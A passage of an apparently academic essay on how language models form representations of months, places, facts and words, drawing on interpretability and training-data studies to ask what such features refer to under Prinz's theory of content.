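Number the months from 1 to 12 and give month j the value cos(30° × j), which traces one wave over the year. Now take any month i, multiply each month's value by its M with month i, and add up the results. The months d before and d after month i have the same M, and their values add up to

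cos(30°(i + d)) + cos(30°(i − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°i)

Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(30°i), so the total is λ cos(30°i), where

λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos 30° + 2C(2) cos 60° + … + 2C(5) cos 150° + C(6) cos 180°

The table has returned the same wave, scaled by λ. A pattern that a table only rescales is called an eigenvector, and word-vector programs use the eigenvectors with the largest λ as coordinates, each scaled by √λ. The sine wave works in the same way, so month i has two coordinates proportional to

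√λ (cos 30°i, sin 30°i)

These points form a circle, with the months in calendar order. Faster waves are also eigenvectors, but they have smaller λ if M falls smoothly with distance. Suppose M is 1 for a month with itself, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 for months one to six apart. Then λ is about 2.2 for the yearly wave and 0.8 for the wave that repeats twice a year, so the circle dominates.

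Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activity of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The word vector for "May" was out of place because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, "May" moved toward its proper position when the prompt made clear that it was a month.

Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, again made up of waves. A linear probe can recover a date because it can add these waves together to approximate a steadily rising line. For the American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that M falls with distance and chose the rate by eye. The broadest patterns this produced resembled those in word vectors and language models, but only qualitatively.

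They then replaced M with zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. The vectors still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. It forms because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In their model of this effect, each word is associated with a time of year, and M for two words depends only on the gap between those times.

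### How often a fact's subject and object occur together

Co-occurrence also helps predict how models represent facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. A relation has a linear representation if a single matrix W and a constant b approximately convert the model's activity for any subject, s, into its activity just before it predicts the object, o:

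o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, by calculating how o changes when s changes slightly. Their main score, causality, measures how often an edit based on this approximation makes the model give a different object. For example, a successful edit to the activity for "Miles Davis" makes the model predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

The researchers reconstructed the batches of text on which the OLMo models had trained, about 2 trillion tokens, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. This count approximates how often the text states the fact, and earlier research had found it quite accurate. It can still include false matches. For example, a passage about a French tourist in Paris, Texas might count toward the link between France and Paris.

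Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences per fact. Relations reliably had nearly perfect linear representations, with causality above 0.9, once that average reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, though some relations became linear with fewer. A model can also produce correct facts without such a representation. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality was only 0.44. The relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 21 times on average.

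The stage of training did not seem to matter across the eight OLMo checkpoints that Merullo and colleagues tested, which ranged from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that had already passed the threshold at the earliest checkpoint were very likely to be linear there. But for OLMo-7B that checkpoint is step 10,000, and most of Pythia's emergent features begin to form around step 1,000, so the first few thousand steps could still have a special role. The result is also a correlation, since nobody changed how often the facts appeared. Relations that people often write about may be easier to represent for other reasons.

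### When does the map form?

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested using checkpoints to find out whether a model organizes separate features for particular places into a coherent geometry suddenly or gradually. Searches have found no study that uses checkpoints to find out when representations of place or time form. Merullo and colleagues studied relations that include some facts about countries, but not their coordinates. Li and colleagues tracked the overall shape of Pythia's and OLMo's activity, not the arrangement of place names. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) compares probes on models of different sizes, but a small finished model is not the same as a large model early in training.

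Pythia would suit such a study. Researchers could train the same probe at each checkpoint and compare it with static vectors computed from the text the model had processed by then. They would need to score the order of places within countries separately, because otherwise a model that had only learned which country each place belongs to would seem to have learned a map.

### Nearby cities appear together because they are near

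Co-occurrence is enough to produce the map, but a city's location can still be a cause of the map because it affects which cities people write about together. Lyon and Grenoble are about 100 kilometers apart, and people write about them together partly because they commute between them, ski in the same mountains and share regional news. If Grenoble were in Brittany, writers would have mentioned it more often with Rennes, and training would probably have put it closer to Rennes in the model's geometry.

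Holding the text fixed would hide this influence, as in the case of the hoax about dogs. Visitors cause doorbells to ring, even though pressing the button makes no difference if we hold the current in the wire fixed. Barenholtz's results are compatible with this influence. He concludes that probes cannot distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, which leaves open what caused the associations.

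Events in the world clearly affected Karkada and colleagues' curve for historical years. It has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Without the wars there would have been no such articles, and presumably no kinks.

Facts about the world other than distance can also cause a map-like arrangement. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were more similar to those of the names of places farther east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". British spelling has no direct connection with longitude, and probably tracks it here because of where Britain had colonies and where American universities are. These are facts about history and institutions. The large role of countries in the probes' success suggests that much of the map comes from such facts.

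Fiction can produce similar statistics without any real places. According to the title of a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Mordor, like dragons, does not exist and so cannot have caused anything in the text, but Tolkien's idea of where it was could have.

The world is therefore a cause of a feature through the statistics if a difference in the world changed which words people wrote together, and if that change in the text affected the feature. For Grenoble, the first condition is easy to accept. Testing the second would require changing the text and retraining the model. Removing every passage that mentions both Lyon and Grenoble might not be enough, because words such as "Alps" could keep the two cities close, just as seasonal words kept the months in order. Researchers have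 more control when they invent the facts, as they have with biographies of imaginary people.

### The city, the distance or the name

If the world is among the causes, we still have to identify the incipient cause to apply Prinz's theory. The answer depends on whether we ask about the model's representation of one city or about a direction for latitude.

The city of Lyon is a good candidate for the content of a Lyon representation. Lyon helped cause the passages that formed the representation, and people's descriptions of the city activate it. But passages about Lyon also meet Prinz's conditions, just as passages about dogs do.

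The name is the nearest cause, since the model receives only the tokens of "Lyon". Names themselves may contain some information about location. Barenholtz's probes scored about 0.5 on Llama-2's vector for a name's last token, before any layer had processed it, perhaps partly because places in the same region often have names with similar endings. But the particular name probably matters little to where the model puts Lyon, just as it would if people had always called dogs "blicks". Vectors for separate Wikipedia articles were better guides to location than vectors for names, which suggests that where the model puts a city depends more on what people write about it than on its name.

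Thousands of places helped to form a direction for latitude, so no single city is its cause. Being a northern place fits Prinz's covariance condition better than distance does, because northern places helped to form the direction and descriptions of them activate it. The distances between places affected which names occurred together, but the name "Oslo" can activate the direction without any other place being involved, so no distance between two places causes that activation. Under Ryder's rule, distance could still be part of the content, as far as it explains why the names occurred together.

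It is hard to tell whether a feature tracks being northern or belonging to certain countries, because each country has its own range of latitudes. Places far from the rest of their country could help separate the two. Réunion, for example, is part of France but lies in the Indian Ocean near Mauritius. If a probe not trained on Réunion placed it near France, that would suggest the model's geometry follows political ties. If the probe placed it near Mauritius, physical nearness or shared regional history would be a better explanation. In both cases, facts about the world would be among the causes of the geometry.

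None of these candidates gives the first encounter a special role. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that a linear representation depends on how many times a subject and an object have occurred together, not on when. If so, two models trained on the same passages in different orders would probably represent the link between France and Paris similarly, even if the first passage to mention both was about the French capital for one model and about Paris, Texas, for the other.

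## Experiments that control what the training data contain

Merullo and colleagues only counted how often facts appeared in a model's training text. Changing the text and retraining the model is a stronger test of what causes a representation to form, and it is easiest when researchers write the text themselves.

### Biographies of people who do not exist

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of about 64,000 invented people. A program gave each person a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current home. James Frida Zhu, for example, was born in Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo. To write a biography, the program chose a sentence pattern for each attribute, filled in the details and shuffled the sentences.

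The program had 25 patterns for each attribute and kept five of them out of each person's training biographies. The tests used only those five. Remembering whole sentences would not help, because a model had to predict "Shanghai" after a sentence about Zhu that was not in its training data.

A model that knows nothing about individuals can still learn how common each answer is. There were 100 equally common subjects, so such a model does best by giving each a probability of 1/100, which is a surprisal of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A lower average surprisal means the model has learned something about particular people.

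The main model had 44 million weights and trained for 16,000 steps. It quickly reached the performance of a model that predicts only from how common each answer is, then stayed there for a long time. It began to link people to their own attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The model's attention heads were changing during the plateau, although its predictions did not improve. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It gives each earlier token a weight, and those with higher weights contribute more.

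Earlier research suggests that when a trained model recalls a fact about a person, an early layer combines the parts of the name, middle layers look up what the weights store about that person, and a late attention layer selects the attribute the sentence requires. Zucchet and colleagues argue that until this last step works, an error in predicting "Shanghai" spreads over many irrelevant tokens and does little to change how the network processes Zhu's name.

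They tested this by restarting training from the same initial weights, using attention patterns from a checkpoint of an earlier run. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier run's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of the untrained network, probably because at those steps the model attended to words that indicate the type of answer, such as "native of", and too little to the name.

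This experiment shows that attention patterns learned during the plateau help the model learn facts, but not that the model recalls those facts in exactly the way described above. Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention to names rose during the plateau. This fits their explanation, but they describe the evidence as purely correlational.

The model learned overall frequencies first and more specific links later, much as Pythia seems to do. But the people in these biographies did not exist, so the same order of learning in Pythia is not evidence that a model has moved from token statistics to things in the world.

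### What the model's representation of Zhu could refer to

Zhu does not exist, so Zhu cannot have caused the model's representation of that name. The biographies of Zhu caused it to form, and further biographies of Zhu would activate it. The biographies therefore meet both of Prinz's conditions, just as passages about dogs do for the dog feature.

The program that wrote the biographies is a worse candidate, because it wrote everyone else's too. But the program also stored a record of Zhu's six attributes, and changing that record would have changed every biography of Zhu. The program could activate the representation again by writing a new biography from the record. The record therefore has the same place in this causal chain as dogs do in the one behind the dog feature.

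It would be odd to conclude that the representation refers to the record, because the biographies describe someone born in Shanghai and a computer record has no birthplace. The natural answer is that the representation refers to nothing, but Prinz's conditions do not give that answer, because both the record and the biographies meet them.

Prinz could add a rule that excludes records and texts. The rule would also help him with the dog feature, because it would exclude passages about dogs and leave dogs themselves. But it could not exclude texts in every case, because people have concepts of novels and recipes.

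The biographies use real city names, which the program took from a list of the world's 800 largest cities and assigned to people at random. Shanghai was on the list because of its size, but its location had no effect on which words appeared with its name, whereas Grenoble's location does have an effect in ordinary text. A probe for city coordinates should therefore find almost nothing in a model trained only on these biographies, which would be a useful comparison for the maps that researchers have found in other models.

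Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the final model does not retain the data it saw before the plateau ended. If so, the first biographies of Zhu helped the model learn to recall facts about anyone, but left no lasting information about Zhu.

In another experiment, they trained a model on several groups of people, one group after another. It learned later groups faster, probably because the attention patterns it had formed on earlier groups still worked. The first group helped cause those patterns, but they are not about that group in particular. Prinz could reply that a general ability to recall facts is not a concept, and that the representation of Zhu began only after the plateau, in which case its first cause would be a later biography.

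### Separate tokens for scenes and speech

Invented biographies describe people who don't exist. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead add to the training data a substitute for the things that words stand for. Symbol grounding is the connection between words and those things.

Wu and colleagues mainly used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. The transcripts include notes about the surroundings, such as "dog is barking". The researchers gave each word one token for its use in these notes and an unrelated token for its use in speech, so the model had to learn any connection between the scene token "dog" and the speech token "dog".

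They trained models from random weights and tested them on 100 nouns, including "dog". In one test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". If the model has connected the two tokens, the note should make the speech token "book" more probable. For each noun v, Wu and colleagues measured

G(v) = average surprisal of v after other scene nouns − average surprisal of v after the matching scene noun

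Suppose the model gives "book" a probability of 0.08 when the note mentions a book and 0.02 when it mentions a toy. The difference in surprisal is log₂(0.08/0.02), or 2 bits.

In GPT-2-style models, surprisal after matching notes fell steadily during training, while surprisal after other notes soon leveled off at a high value. LSTMs showed little difference between the two.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether co-occurrence could explain the gains. They divided the training text into 512-token chunks and counted, for each noun, how many contained both its scene token and its speech token. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the logarithm of this count predicted each noun's gain. The fit improved sharply early in training and then got worse, although the average gain kept growing. They conclude that the models relied on co-occurrence at first and on something richer later.

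The fit may have worsened for another reason. Suppose a model needs 200 of these stretches to connect a pair of tokens. Early in training, it will have connected the common pairs but not the rare ones, so co-occurrence will predict the gains well. Once it has connected every pair, the remaining differences between nouns must have other causes. Co-occurrence will then predict the gains poorly, even though the model learned every connection from co-occurrence.

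A stronger test would be to remove every stretch of training data that contains both the scene token and the speech token for "dog", then retrain the model. The model could then connect the two tokens only indirectly, for example because the scene token "dog" appears near the scene token "barking" and the speech token "dog" appears near the speech token "barking".

Wu and colleagues traced the connection to attention heads in the middle layers, which carry information from the scene token to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. They found similar heads when they ran the experiment with photographs instead of notes. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into lists of numbers for the language model.

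In that version, they looked for heads that drew mostly on the part of the photograph showing the object. At step 20,000, about 32 heads on average met their looser criterion, but switching them off gave the model almost the same surprisal as switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers (9.96 compared with 9.95). At step 300,000, switching them off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it only to 8.11. The heads therefore attended to the object before they contributed more to predictions than random heads did.

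Scene tokens are only stand-ins for things. A transcriber had to recognize a dog and write "dog" before the model received the scene token, and might have used the same word for a toy dog or a picture of one. Wu and colleagues call the transcriber's notes a proxy, and say that this version of the experiment can be seen as a study of how models connect symbols to each other. Either dogs or notes about dogs could have first caused the connection for "dog", so the original problem remains.

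Photographs don't need a transcriber to describe the dog, because light from the dog affects the image whether or not anyone calls it a dog. But a theory of content would still have to explain why the model's representation is about the dog and not the photograph, just as it has to explain why a child's representation is about the dog and not the retinal image.

### Tracing an induction head to its training text

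Researchers can also start with part of a trained network and trace it back to the passages that formed it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* for induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text, as Pythia's induction features do.

They estimated the influence of each training passage z with

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the passage, and ∇L(z) is how fast that loss changes with each of the head's weights. H describes the curvature of the overall training loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the head's weights would move if the passage counted slightly more in training. The function f measures how strongly the head raises the score of the correct next token in repeated random text, and ∇f is how fast f changes with each weight.

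If the model had only one weight, with ∇L(z) = −0.2 and H = 4, counting the passage more would raise that weight at a rate of 0.2/4 = 0.05. If f rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight, the passage's influence is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. A positive influence means the passage should strengthen the head.

The formula assumes that the model's weights have reached a minimum of the training loss, which is not true while an induction head is still forming. It also estimates only a passage's direct effect on the head's own weights, so it misses any effect the passage has by changing other parts of the network that the head relies on.

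Chen and colleagues therefore tested the estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. For an induction head in the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 passages from steps 1,000 to 1,999. Retraining the model without letting the highest-scoring passages change the weights delayed or weakened the head, and retraining it with extra copies of those passages made the head form sooner. Doing the same with random passages had little effect.

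The highest-scoring passages were full of repetition. They included computer code, mathematical text in LaTeX, a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg", and an XML file of color settings. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to write scripts that generated text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised the head's score from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest.

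But the head could form without these particular passages. The retrained models eventually reached similar scores, whether the researchers had suppressed the passages or added copies. The head also kept developing when they prevented a random 95% of passages in the period from changing the weights. High-scoring passages from earlier or later in training could replace those from steps 1,400 to 1,500, so their effect did not depend on where they originally appeared in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation, which repetitive text speeds up.

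Repeated text is therefore a better answer than XML to what caused the head, since it occurs in all these formats. It also meets Prinz's covariance condition, because it activates the head in all nearby worlds. People sometimes repeat a name because they are still writing about the same person, but the head also responds to repeated random tokens, so it does not depend on people or any other kind of thing outside text. If the head has a content, it is presumably repetition in text. A rule that no part of a network can have text as its content would therefore be wrong about this head.

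It is less clear that this cause is specific to one head. Passages that scored highly for one induction head also affected other induction heads. In the model with 160 million weights, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others. The passages seem to better explain why the model learns to continue repeated text than why a particular head does so.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoder features only in a preliminary way. The highest-scoring passages for one feature in a Pythia model contained LaTeX, and those for another contained many line breaks. The researchers did not report retraining a model to test these examples.

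*Concept Influence* (2026) proposes estimating a passage's influence on a direction that represents a concept, instead of its influence on the model's loss for a particular test sentence. It argues that loss-based estimates depend too much on the test sentence's wording. For example, if every test sentence for a dog feature contained the word "dog", passages with that word might score highly even if the feature had formed mainly from passages about terriers and puppies.

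### An experiment on the dog feature

Retraining could show whether a dog feature forms in response to the token "dog" or to passages about dogs, whatever their wording. Researchers could train Pythia-160M on several versions of its training text, keeping the initial random weights and everything else the same. Since the feature might change quickly, they would need a checkpoint about every 50 steps. They could stop at step 5,000, which is less than 4% of the usual run. The amount of computation should be manageable, given that Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for all their training and evaluation.

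At each checkpoint, the researchers would test the feature on new passages, such as a recipe for hot dogs and a story about a terrier that never uses the word "dog". They should fit a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint, because a crosscoder's shared activations could hide the feature's early response. The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Training text | If the feature starts with the token | If the feature starts with the topic |
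|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | It responds to "hot dog" before it responds to the terrier story | It responds to the terrier story when it first forms, and only weakly to "hot dog" |
| Half the passages about dogs use "blick" instead of "dog" | Separate features form for "dog" and "blick", and may merge later | One feature forms and responds to both words from the start |
| "Dog" replaces "bolt" in passages about hardware | The new feature responds to both animals and hardware | The new feature responds to animals but not hardware |
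| No passage contains "dog", but passages about terriers and puppies remain | Only features for words such as "terrier" form at first | A feature for the whole topic still forms, though perhaps later |

The researchers would also need to remove an equal number of unrelated passages in a control version, in case having less text delayed the feature. They should repeat the experiment with different random starting weights, because a single run might produce an unusual result.

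If one feature responded to both "dog" and "blick" from the start, it would not be tied to a single token. But it could still depend on which words occur together, because both words would appear near "leash" and "barked". Researchers could test this by swapping nouns within the passages, turning "The dog chewed the leash" into "The leash chewed the dog". This keeps the same words together but changes what the passages claim about dogs. If the feature still formed as usual, co-occurrence would probably be enough to explain it. If it did not, either the false claims or the changed word order might be the reason, so the researchers would need to try other ways of changing the claims.

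Researchers could test the influence of the world itself by generating text from a simulation in which artificial writers describe artificial dogs. In one version, the dogs would meow and the writers would report it accurately. In the other, the dogs would bark but the writers would say they meowed. If the two versions produced the same text, training on either would produce the same feature, as in the dog hoax.

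Comparing the accurate version with one in which dogs barked and the reports accurately said so would show whether a change in the dogs could change the feature through the text. The version with false reports would show that the feature could change in the same way even if the dogs didn't. Neither result would settle whether the feature was about dogs or text.

A further version could test whether a feature's first cause has a lasting effect. Researchers would train one model on text in which "dog" appears only in passages about foxes for the first 2,000 steps and only in passages about dogs after that. They would compare it with a model whose training text has "dog" only in passages about dogs throughout. The results for biographies and induction heads suggest that enough later training might remove most of the difference.

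Even if the two features ended up responding to exactly the same passages, Prinz could still hold that they referred to different animals, as the concepts of the children on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different liquids. But each child keeps drinking the liquid that first caused her concept, whereas the model would have received almost all its passages containing "dog" after the foxes were gone.
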